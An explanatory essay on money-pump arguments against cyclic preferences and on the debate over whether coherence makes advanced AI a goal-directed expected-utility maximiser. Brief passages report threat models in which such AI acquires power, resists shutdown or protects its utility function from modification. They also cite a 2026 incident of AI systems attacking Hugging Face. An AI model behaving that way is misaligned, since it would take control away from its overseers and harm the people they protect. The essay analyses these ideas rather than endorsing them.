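# Intransitive preferences, money pumps and the coherence argument about AI

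## The money-pump argument against cyclic preferences

Preferences are intransitive when an agent's rankings of pairs of options do not fit into a single order. The simplest case is a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent would choose, have traditionally regarded such cycles as a fault. Their best-known argument is the money pump: a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The argument has since spread from philosophy and economics to AI safety, where some researchers hold that a capable AI system will avoid such losses and will therefore act as an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent's preferences can be represented by giving each outcome a number and ranking options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

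### Preferences and axioms

Strict preference, indifference and preferential gaps are all defined using one relation, "X is at least as preferred as Y". An agent strictly prefers X to Y when this relation holds between X and Y in that order but not in the reverse order. It is indifferent when each is at least as preferred as the other, so any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. It has a preferential gap when neither is at least as preferred as the other, and some small improvements to one still leave the agent without a preference. For example, someone facing Sartre's choice between caring for their mother and fighting for their country will probably stay torn if the army adds ten dollars to the pay.

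Acyclicity is the requirement that strict preferences never run in a circle. Transitivity demands more, and it is one of four axioms that go back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, works with this version:

- Completeness: for any two options, at least one is at least as preferred as the other.
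- Transitivity: if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z.
- Independence: an agent that strictly prefers X to Y also strictly prefers a lottery between X and Z to the same lottery with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it strictly prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and strictly prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z.

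Given these axioms, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that X is at least as preferred as Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under option X and the sums run over all outcomes. (This holds for options with finitely many possible outcomes; more general versions need a further axiom.) The converse holds too. A textbook chapter called *Risk* accordingly gives the result as an "if and only if", with a fifth axiom, Reduction, for the way lotteries combine.

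The theorem gives nobody a reason to satisfy the axioms. Money pumps are supposed to supply the reason.

### Mr. S. and the three professorships

In the first example, from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), a department head offers Mr. S. a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B because the higher rank outweighs the $500 difference in salary, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But the $1,000 difference between A and C is enough to outweigh rank, so he prefers C to A.

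Their main argument against Mr. S. relies on a principle of rational choice rather than a money pump. They propose that a rational chooser picks an option to which he prefers no other. Mr. S. can't do this, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. The argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that preferences between pairs settle what to choose from three, which Rabinowicz disputes in *Money Pump with Foresight*. An option can be worth choosing from the full set even if the chooser prefers one of the others when comparing just the two. In a perfectly symmetrical cycle, one might reasonably regard all the options as equally worth choosing. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if it leaves some option worth choosing from the full set.

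The department head's bribes appear only afterwards, as an illustration. He lets Mr. S. have B instead of C for a small payment, then A instead of B for another $25. As Mr. S. walks away satisfied, the department head reminds him that he prefers C to A. The story ends there, before a third payment. A footnote credits the example to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation.

Gustafsson thinks it is unclear whether Davidson and colleagues meant to show that Mr. S. pays for something he could have kept. In his own, unambiguous retelling, a professor starts with contract A, pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps, and ends up with contract A again, $60 poorer. The term "money pump" dates from 1965.

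### Why foresight stops the standard pump

The argument needs only one payment. A souring of A, written A-, is identical to A except that it is worse in one respect the agent cares about. Here, A- is the full professorship minus $20. Suppose Mr. S. holds A, and the dean offers him C for A, then B for C, then A- for B. If Mr. S. treats each offer as the only decision he will ever make, he accepts all three and ends up with the job he started with, minus $20.

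For the pump to show that Mr. S. is irrational, he has to know the whole schedule beforehand, since losing money to somebody with better information isn't evidence of that. But if he knows the schedule, he can use backward induction, which means predicting his choices at later steps and taking those predictions into account at earlier ones. If he held B, he would pay for A-. So when he holds C and the dean offers B, accepting would lead to A-. He prefers C to A-, so he would refuse. The opening offer is therefore a choice between C and A, and he takes C. He stops there, as an assistant professor on $6,000, having lost nothing.

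By the 1990s many philosophers thought this objection had refuted the argument, including Rabinowicz, who had said so in print. In the autumn of 1997 he found a version of the argument that avoids the objection. In this version the exploiter is persistent, so an offer refused in one of the three rounds is repeated in the next. In the last round Mr. S. accepts whatever he is offered, because no more offers follow. If he took C in the first round, he is offered B in the second. Accepting leads to A-, while refusing only delays B by a round, and he prefers A- to B, so he accepts. If he refused C in the first round, he is offered it again in the second. Accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, and he prefers B to C, so he accepts. At the start, he therefore foresees that he will end up with A- if he trades and B if he refuses. Since he prefers A- to B, he trades, and he ends up paying for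 the job he already had despite his full foresight.

This reasoning depends on what Mr. S. would do after refusing the opening offer, and it implies that refusing is a mistake. Someone who has just made one mistake might expect to make others. Gustafsson shows how the argument can fail. Suppose Mr. S. predicts that if he took C at the start, he would mistakenly refuse B twice and end up with C. Refusing the opening offer leads to B, which he prefers to C, so refusing is now rational. The mistakes he predicted would occur only after he had irrationally accepted the opening offer, and he need not trust himself to choose rationally at that point.

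Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* avoids the problem by dropping backward induction. The agent holds a pint each of three flavours of ice cream that she ranks in a circle, and each swap improves her holdings whether or not she makes the others. After three swaps, she has the same three pints and less money. But the argument requires goods that come in interchangeable units, preferences that do not depend on what she already has, and choices that do not causally influence one another. It therefore does not apply to Mr. S., who cannot hold three professorships at once.

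### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) found a better design in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Mr. S. again starts with A. The dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the conversation. If Mr. S. refuses all three, he keeps A and pays nothing.

| Offer | If he accepts | Where refusing leads | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 to keep the full professorship | A- | B | Accept |
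| Swap it for the associate professorship | B | C | Accept |
| Swap it for the assistant professorship | C | A | Accept |

The table reads from the bottom up. At the last offer, Mr. S. would trade A for C. Refusing B at the offer before that would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B, so he would accept it. This means that refusing to pay at the outset would leave him with B, and he prefers A-, the full professorship minus $20. He therefore pays the $20 at the first offer, even though he could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers.

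This design avoids the doubt about trusting oneself after a mistake because every move that backward induction recommends ends the sequence. The proof needs only the assumption that Mr. S. stays rational, and trusts himself to stay rational, at points he can reach without irrational moves. Suppose refusing to pay the $20 were rational. Then he is still rational, and still trusts himself, when the dean offers B. Suppose refusing B were also rational. Then he would foresee taking C at the last offer, so he would be giving up B for C, which is irrational because he prefers B. So he would take B. He can foresee this from the start, so he knows that refusing to pay gets him B when he could have had A-, which he prefers. Refusing to pay is therefore irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

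The scheme extends to cycles of any length, with one more offer for each extra option. If Mr. S. would always pay one cent more to move one step up his circle, however much he had already spent, a long enough run of offers would get him to hand over more than a million dollars at the first step. Gustafsson's objection is that Mr. S. follows a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in a respect he cares about and better in none. The size of the loss doesn't matter to this objection, and the loss need not be of money.

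### The premises

Gustafsson sets out what the argument assumes. The premises that carry most of the weight are these:

- Unexploitability: it is irrational knowingly to pay for what one could have kept for free by walking away.
- A price for every preference: whoever strictly prefers X to Y would give up something, perhaps very little, to have X and not Y.
- Decision-tree separability: what it is rational to choose now depends only on options still open, not on those given up earlier.
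- No rational luck: if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are irrational everywhere.

He also needs the restricted form of backward induction just described, and the assumption that the sequence of offers is possible. The premise about price prevents an agent from escaping the pump by never paying for anything. But an agent who cared only about whole coins might have no payment small enough to make. Gustafsson handles this case with a lottery, in which the agent accepts some chance of losing a coin instead of paying one for certain, and the exploiter still risks nothing.

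### Rare pumps, resolute agents and finer descriptions

Few people are ever offered a series of bribes like the dean's, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has objected that an agent may think such an offer unlikely. Gustafsson answers with the premise about luck, that whether someone is rational should not depend on whom they happen to meet. I find little wrong with that as a claim about rationality, but it limits what the argument can establish.

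He says the argument is not meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones tend to do harm. An agent with cyclic preferences may lose nothing in a world without exploiters and still count as irrational.

A more ambitious reply is that Mr. S. can refuse every offer if he is what Edward McClennen calls "resolute", meaning that he adopts a plan at the start and sticks to it even where he would otherwise choose differently. He then keeps A for free. Gustafsson asks how Mr. S. could refuse the dean's last offer when he still prefers C to A. If he keeps A against his own preference, that choice is irrational. If adopting the plan changed his preferences so that he now favours A, he escaped by giving up the cycle, and "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If the plan made it impossible for him to deviate, as the ropes did for Odysseus, he had an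 option that the original problem did not include, and the exploiter could attach a cost to it.

A defender who rejects separability will say that the charge of choosing irrationally "at that moment" assumes the point in dispute, and the charge does depend on separability. Still, the details of the case favour Gustafsson. By the last offer, Mr. S. no longer risks paying, and C is free. If he is resolute, he turns down a job he prefers to keep to a plan that no longer protects him. Rabinowicz views resoluteness more favourably, as a real and useful capacity for self-control that people have in varying degrees, but he does not think that rationality requires it.

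Mr. S. might also object that the options have been misdescribed. He prefers A- to B, but he may not prefer "A- when I could have kept A" to B, and in that case he can refuse to pay without acting against any preference. Gustafsson replies that if any redescription is allowed, no pattern of choice could violate any requirement, since a fine enough description would remove every inconsistency. He proposes to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. A mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat may rationally care that the child got it fairly, so fairness can make two outcomes different. In Gustafsson's view, having been pumped does not, because the lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost.

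That reply is harder to accept at the opening offer, where Mr. S. has not yet lost anything. Gustafsson answers that Mr. S. can already predict that he will not keep A, and so should regard it as a cost that will be sunk. This is probably the most contestable step in his defence. He acknowledges that it takes him beyond a purely formal theory of rationality to one that restricts what people may care about. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to mind being exploited in itself can therefore resist the argument.

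Money-pump arguments may also prove too much. In one example, an agent gets an endless series of offers, each adding a little money, but must return everything and pay a fee if it accepts them all. An agent who simply prefers more money to less seems bound to accept every offer and end up worse off. Gustafsson answers that an agent who foresaw accepting all the later offers would refuse the first, so rationality cannot require accepting them all. He concedes that such an agent must forgo some sure gain wherever it stops. His premise therefore rules out only paying for what one could have kept, not every failure to take a free benefit.

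### The case for cyclic preferences

People can have cyclic preferences without being confused. Rabinowicz borrows an example from George Schumm about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. Some shades are so close that the buyer can see a difference in only one colour between any two boxes, and she prefers the box that looks better in that colour. With the right shades, her preferences form a cycle, even though her rule of choosing what is better in one respect and no worse in any other is very hard to fault. Mr. S. likewise has a decent reason for each of his three comparisons.

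Rabinowicz argues that if preferences can be well grounded in this way, their being exploitable does not settle whether they are rational, because an attitude's grounds matter as well as its consequences. He compares a married couple with joint assets. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, the husband prefers z to y, and a trader who deals with each of them in turn can charge them for trades that bring them back to where they started. Neither spouse is irrational. Perhaps Mr. S. at successive moments is like the couple and lacks coordination over time, which is desirable but not required by reason.

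The comparison is loose because the spouses disagree, whereas Mr. S. has the same preferences at every step and knows it. Gustafsson makes this point against a similar defence based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players with opposed preferences both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He argues that choosers who agree about everything ought to be able to avoid such a result. This objection does not defeat the appeal to grounds, however. Even Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, who built the best pump available, expressly left open whether vulnerability to it proves irrationality.

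Gustafsson reports a different defence from Arif Ahmed, whose agent regulates itself by avoiding, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not have picked from the full menu of plans. Since A- is plainly worse than A, such an agent refuses to pay in the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson objects that the proof by contradiction still applies to this agent, and he adds a pump designed to exploit it. Suppose Mr. S. holds a lottery ticket that gives him each of the three jobs with a probability of one third. The dean offers to leave him alone for $20. If Mr. S. refuses, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer, for $40, the job that Mr. S. prefers to the one he has drawn. Mr. S. will accept that swap whatever he draws, provided his preferences are strong enough to outweigh the fee. Refusing therefore leaves him with the same one-third chance of each job, minus $40. None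 of the options he can actually secure is one he would have picked from the full menu, so self-regulation rules out neither paying nor refusing, and he pays the $20.

The lottery also shows a conflict within Mr. S.'s preferences, whether or not a dean exploits them. Whichever job is drawn, Mr. S. would rather pay $40 and have the swapped job. Yet together the swaps leave him with the same chances of each job as before, and $40 poorer. Anyone who defends cyclic preferences has to give up one of two very plausible principles. The first is that a gamble is better if its result is better however the draw comes out. The second is that a gamble is worse if it offers the same chances of the same things at a higher price.

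### From cycles to transitivity

The argument so far covers only strict cycles, but transitivity rules out other preferences too. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. The drinker's preferences are intransitive because he is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but not between one and three. They contain no strict cycle, however, and the Upfront Money Pump does not force him to pay.

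To cover such cases, Gustafsson turns indifference into strict preference by making one option slightly worse. Suppose Mr. S. still prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between C and A. If A- is A minus $20, he should prefer C to A- while still preferring A- to B. B, C and A- then form a strict cycle, and the pump works again. This step assumes that making one of two options even slightly worse breaks an indifference between them, which Gustafsson admits is a special case of transitivity. He therefore offers a second argument, which builds a strict cycle out of gambles and assumes that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as good in every event and better in some.

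Both routes to full transitivity also assume completeness. An agent may find A at least as preferred as B, and B at least as preferred as C, but have a preferential gap between A and C. This violates transitivity without creating a cycle to exploit. Gustafsson therefore needs a separate money pump, with further premises, to argue against gaps. Without completeness, his arguments support a weaker requirement he calls strong acyclicity, which says that if each option in a chain is at least as preferred as the next, the agent must not strictly prefer the last to the first.

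## Yudkowsky's argument that capable AI will be coherent, and Shah's objection

Gustafsson's argument concerns what is rational, whereas an argument about AI requires a prediction that the systems people build will lack cyclic preferences and similar faults. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to write about the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known case for that prediction in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His argument that avoiding dominated strategies will make capable AI an expected-utility maximiser has become known as the coherence argument.

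### From pizza to probabilities

Yudkowsky imagines that he prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Starting with a slice of mushroom pizza, he pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, and is a penny poorer. In an earlier version by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

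Both stories use the simple money pump, which an agent with foresight can avoid, but the Upfront Money Pump could replace it. Yudkowsky adds that the penny can stand for anything the agent could have used, such as the time it spent moving slices around. This helps the argument when the agent is a machine, because a machine that keeps cycling through the same options wastes time and electricity even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

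Removing cycles from an agent's preferences leaves a ranking, which is much less than a utility function. To get from rankings to quantities, Yudkowsky describes Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. She gave 4 apples per orange in the first trade but accepted 2 and then 3 apples for an orange in the later ones, so no single price fits all three trades. Yudkowsky claims more generally that whenever no consistent set of prices fits an agent's trades, some rearrangement of them would have left the agent with more of one thing and no less of any other.

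His example for probabilities is a version of the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that psychologists find in many people:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | 100% |
| 1B | $5 million | 90% |
| 2A | $1 million | 50% |
| 2B | $5 million | 45% |

Most people prefer 1A to 1B, and most prefer 2B to 2A. No utility function allows both. If 1A is better than 1B, then

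u($1M) > 0.9 · u($5M) + 0.1 · u($0).

Halving both sides and adding 0.5 · u($0) gives

0.5 · u($1M) + 0.5 · u($0) > 0.45 · u($5M) + 0.55 · u($0),

which means that 2A is better than 2B. The second pair of gambles is just the first pair with a coin toss in front, so the two preferences together violate the independence axiom.

Yudkowsky uses a switch, which starts at A, to show how the violation loses the player money. He will toss a coin. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player gets gamble 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss, the player is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player is now choosing between 1A and 1B, and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. The player would have been better off leaving the switch at A, whichever way the coin landed.

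A player with foresight also escapes this trap. Anyone who knows they will pay to move the switch back has no reason to pay to move it in the first place. The player keeps both preferences and loses nothing, so here too a defender of the coherence argument needs a pump that works on players with foresight.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls these examples intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs. To support the claim that choice under uncertainty must follow expected utility, he cites the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration. His case rests on the number of such results, which he compares to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He thinks none of expected utility's academic competitors has a comparable family of theorems behind it. There is a separate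 dispute over whether the theorems show that choice under uncertainty must follow expected utility.

### From avoiding losses to having goals

The philosopher Elliott Thornley notes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that writers who conclude that advanced AI will maximise expected utility typically go on to say that it will appear goal-directed, acquire power and resources, and fight attempts to shut it down. Goal-directed behaviour here means behaviour aimed at bringing about certain outcomes in the world, though everyone in this debate uses the term informally. The full argument therefore involves two inferences, first from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility, and then from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals.

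Yudkowsky's essay argues, with qualifications, for the inference to expected utility. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very capable machine may act incoherently somewhere. But if it is much more capable than people, they won't be able to see where, so it will look coherent to them. Elsewhere he gives a reason to expect this, which the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). If people can predict a failure of coherence easily enough, a sufficiently strong and general optimisation process should already have removed it.

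This reasoning is plausible for losses that a system actually suffers, but less so for losses that it would suffer only in some unusual situation. Gustafsson could ignore that difference because he holds that rationality cannot depend on whom one happens to meet. But the difference matters when predicting what AI systems will be like, because neither a system nor its makers have a reason to remove a fault that never causes a loss. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025), Adam Bales concludes that the inference from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails, though he thinks the way it fails can teach us something about how to model advanced AI.

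### Shah's twitching robot

Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, disputed the inference from coherence to goals in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He accepted for the sake of argument that a highly capable AI will look like an expected-utility maximiser, but objected that we can't infer anything from this about what it will do.

His argument starts from an agent's policy, the complete rule that gives its action after every possible history of the world so far. For any policy at all, Shah defines

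U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step. Any agent that acts differently at some step scores 0 there, so its total is lower. The policy therefore maximises U, whatever the policy is.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it twitches left or right once a second, following a list that somebody filled in by tossing a coin for every possible history. Its first three seconds might go like this:

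| Twitches so far | Next twitch on the list | U for left | U for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Left, right | Right | 0 | 1 |

A robot that follows the list scores 3, and one that departs from it anywhere scores at most 2. (If departing from the list could make the robot last longer and so collect more points, U would have to stay at 0 after the first departure.) The robot that follows the list is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. It has no use for money or power, and if someone unplugs it, a suitable U also gives the maximum score for stopping at that moment.

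The same trick works for Yudkowsky's pizza customer. Let U be 1 for paying the penny after being offered pineapple, 1 for then accepting onion, and 1 for then accepting mushroom. The customer who trades in a circle now maximises utility, and the strategy is no longer dominated, because on this description the customer wanted exactly that sequence of events.

This is the objection about finer descriptions again, but Gustafsson's answer is much less useful here. His answer is a requirement on what an agent may reasonably care about, and we can't use that to predict what a machine will care about.

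### Histories and states

Shah explains why the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is nearly empty in this setting. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, and if the world is deterministic and the agent can predict it, there are no lotteries to choose between. The main remaining requirement is that the agent rank outcomes transitively. When the outcomes are entire histories of the universe, only one ever happens, so an observer can always rank that one above the rest, and the agent never gets a chance to contradict the ranking. Shah later accepted that the theorem has more content if one also knows how the agent would choose in situations it never meets, but he didn't think this rescued the argument about AI.

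The theorem constrains behavior more when the outcomes are world states (snapshots of the world at one time), because an agent that cares only about states wastes its money if it pays to return to the state it left. Ngo illustrates the contrast with Omohundro's example of an agent that pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, to Berkeley and back to San Francisco. The agent's preferences are cyclic if it cares only about where it is, but if it cares about whole histories, it may like round trips.

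However, no axiom requires an agent to care only about states, so anyone who wants that restriction has to argue for it separately. The restriction would also exclude some ordinary human aims. One of Ngo's examples is an author who wants at least one person to read their book in every year of the next thousand. There may be no single moment at which the state of the world contains enough information to show whether the author succeeded. Ngo credits Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

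Ngo adds that a real agent never returns to exactly the same state, since it is older and has new memories. People ignore such differences when they judge whether someone is being inconsistent, but the axioms do not specify which differences to ignore. Ngo later wrote that he stood by the post's general argument but was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had based it on. The point about memories does not depend on those definitions.

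### What Shah grants

Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent. It might have an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about many kinds of outcomes, without that knowledge ever affecting its movements. He fully agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build AI, and the coherence argument was supposed not to rely on such facts.

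Shah also grants that a system built to maximise an explicit utility function would probably be goal-directed. Someone would have to write the function down, so it would have to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to describe goals. The twitching robot's utility function U, by contrast, is as long as the list of its twitches.

Shah also does not dispute that a system with goals may be dangerous. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* argues that AI systems will tend to protect their utility functions from modification. Shah points out that Omohundro defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals, so his conclusions already assume that the system has them.

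In a review of his own post a year later, Shah wrote that people probably would build goal-directed AI, and that he was disputing only the claim that a theorem shows AI will be goal-directed. In a further comment, he asked readers to imagine a deterministic universe in which an AI can predict everything. To work there, the argument for danger would have to get from transitivity alone to a threat to humanity, and it is very hard to see how it could.

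### Kosoy and Grace reply

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, reviewed Shah's post and accepted its central claim. But she thought Yudkowsky had instead meant that an agent with goals must be an expected-utility maximiser, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it. This is a fair reading of the essay, whose agents already want pizza, fruit or lives saved. On that reading, Shah has refuted a claim that Yudkowsky did not make, but Yudkowsky's argument gives no evidence that an AI will have goals, because it assumes them. Shah replied to such critics that readers had come away with the stronger claim, whether or not Yudkowsky intended it.

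Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, objects in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that Shah treats the question as one of logical implication rather than probability. Coherence may leave every behaviour possible and still make some much more likely than others.

To explain how, she separates what an agent does from the preferences that produce its behaviour. In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, and next accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the classes that the upgrade was for. An observer could invent a strange preference that this sequence satisfies perfectly. But if the assistant's choices come from wanting the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and it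 weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, then it is wasting something it values and has a reason to change.

An incoherent agent might reform itself, its makers might correct it, or more coherent competitors might displace it. Grace expects the reformed agent to resemble the old one with less internal conflict. For example, an agent that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a strong desire for one exact sequence of red and blue balls. The agent will also pursue its existing goals harder, because it no longer works against itself.

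Grace doesn't know how strong the force is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent about the Allais gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that the argument may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences. In the discussion that followed, she and Shah largely agreed. Both accepted that an agent with weak or conflicting goals has some reason to become more strongly goal-directed. Shah doubted the earlier step from being intelligent to having any goals, and he questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cared about anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) takes much the same position, that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, given a minimal amount of goal-directedness to begin with.

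In the top comment under Grace's post, Ngo disagreed, arguing that the missing piece was an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser, and that better probabilities would not supply it. Grace relies on preferences inside the agent, but she explains them as a tendency to favour certain outcomes, which again describes behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in a video game. Health points are related to health, and one can prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn little about livers.

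Ngo is right that nobody has a good theory of what an AI's internal preferences are, but his objection is weaker against Grace's point about makers and competitors. The preferences that matter there are the user's, and nobody doubts that those exist. The gym user can notice a dollar a week going missing and replace the assistant without any theory of its motives.

### The argument in 2026

The dispute resumed in 2026, when Yudkowsky commented on Shah's post that the objection had missed how the argument works. He gave the example of reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. If the score depends on later outcomes, strategies that run in circles will score badly, and training will remove them. He said evolution had done the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. He granted that an AI could in principle have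 an infinitely strong preference for a history full of circular trades, but said training would eliminate that preference. As evidence, he cited a July 2026 incident in which AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People disagree about what the incident shows about AI motives in general. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticises attempts to explain it by the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek power.

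Another commenter replied that the argument needs a reason to think the AI cares about outcomes, as well as the claim that an AI which cares about outcomes, and is very good at getting them, will behave in the ways people fear. Shah's point was that the first part is necessary. Yudkowsky's remark about training supplies such a reason, and the commenter thought it a good one because developers already train AI on the results of long tasks. But it is a fact about how companies train their systems and does not follow from any requirement of coherence.

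The commenter illustrated the gap with a class of teenagers trading on a pretend stock market, who don't care about ending up with play money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. They will pass up obvious profits, and no coherence theorem rules this out. Someone replied that these players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who traded consistently. That is true if the other players want money, so the reply again relies on somebody caring about the outcome.

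Part of the disagreement was over what "coherence arguments" means. One participant insisted that the term had always covered a wide family of arguments, including arguments about training like Yudkowsky's. If the term is used that way, Shah's title claims too much. But the conclusion needs the same premises whatever the argument is called, and the reply to Yudkowsky seems correct about which premises those are.

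Yudkowsky's appeal to training is still the better argument for expecting goal-directed AI. Developers do train AI systems to perform tasks, and this rules out the twitching robot, because random twitching would fail at almost any task. How far the argument extends depends on what counts towards the score in training. If wasted money or time lowers the score, training will tend to remove the behaviour that wastes it. But training won't select against cyclic preferences among options that earn the same score, provided that cycling through them doesn't lower the score either.

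## Thornley's objection: no theorem, and no need for complete preferences

Shah accepted for the sake of argument that a capable AI will look like an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley disputes that step. In his 2023 post he defines a coherence theorem as a theorem that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The coherence argument needs at least one such theorem, and he claims there are none. He adds that money pumps can't substitute for a theorem, because an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid every dominated strategy.

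### What the cited theorems prove

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links four axioms to a utility function and has no premise about losses. Thornley checked the other results that people cite:

| Theorem | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Savage | Axioms about preferences between uncertain prospects | The agent maximises expected utility, with probabilities derived from its preferences |
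| Bolker–Jeffrey | A different set of axioms about preferences | The agent maximises expected utility |
| Dutch books | The agent bets according to its degrees of belief | Some set of bets guarantees it a loss exactly when those beliefs break the laws of probability, or when it updates them by a non-standard rule |
| Cox | Axioms about degrees of belief | The degrees of belief behave like probabilities |
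| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences over actions in given circumstances | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that exclude no possible circumstances |

Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs, so an agent with coherent probabilities could still have cyclic preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, comes closest to what the argument needs, but it assumes two of the axioms the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

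Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who set out to derive expected utility from avoiding "vulnerabilities". Omohundro left out completeness, and so treated the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity.

One could repair the argument by using money-pump arguments to establish completeness and transitivity, then applying the complete class theorem. Thornley accepts that this would correct the error. The repair depends mostly on completeness, because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume it.

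### Two ways to lack a preference

Thornley argues that an agent with no strict preference between two options may have a preferential gap rather than be indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be unable to decide, and still be unable to decide when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley is responding to the idea that completeness needs no argument because an agent offered two things has to choose something, and must be indifferent if it doesn't reliably choose either.

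The egg and the album show that preferences can be incomplete, but adding a dollar isn't by itself a conclusive test of whether someone's are. Gustafsson's coffee drinker shows the same pattern. He prefers three lumps of sugar to one but has no preference between two lumps and either of those, yet his preferences are complete and violate transitivity instead. In *Small amendment arguments* (2025), van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens derive the exact conditions of rationality under which tests like this reveal incompleteness.

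### A pump that permits a loss

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest money pump for a gap. It has two steps and involves three options: A is the egg, A- is the egg minus a dollar, and B is the album.

1. The agent takes A or goes on.
2. If it went on, it takes A- or B.

The agent has no preference between A and B, so it may go on. It has no preference between A- and B either, so it may then take A-. It would end up with the egg minus a dollar when it could have had the egg for free.

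But the agent's preferences don't force it to do this. It could take the egg at the first step or the album at the second without acting against a preference, whereas Mr. S. had to pay the dean because of his preferences. An exploiter also can't rely on this pump, since the agent may swap the egg for the album and pay nothing.

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. This policy removes even the chance of a loss. An agent that gives up the egg must then take the album, a choice its preferences alone had left open.

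Thornley proves that following the policy never requires acting against a strict preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what it will be offered, and that it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent can take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z.

1. Assume that, after going on, the policy forces it to act against a strict preference. It must reject Y because Y is worse than X, and choose Z, even though it strictly prefers Y to Z.
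2. It strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so by transitivity it strictly prefers X to Z.
3. Both Y and Z are therefore worse than X. The agent could have foreseen this, so it would have taken X and never faced the second choice.

This contradicts the assumption, and the same reasoning extends to longer series of offers.

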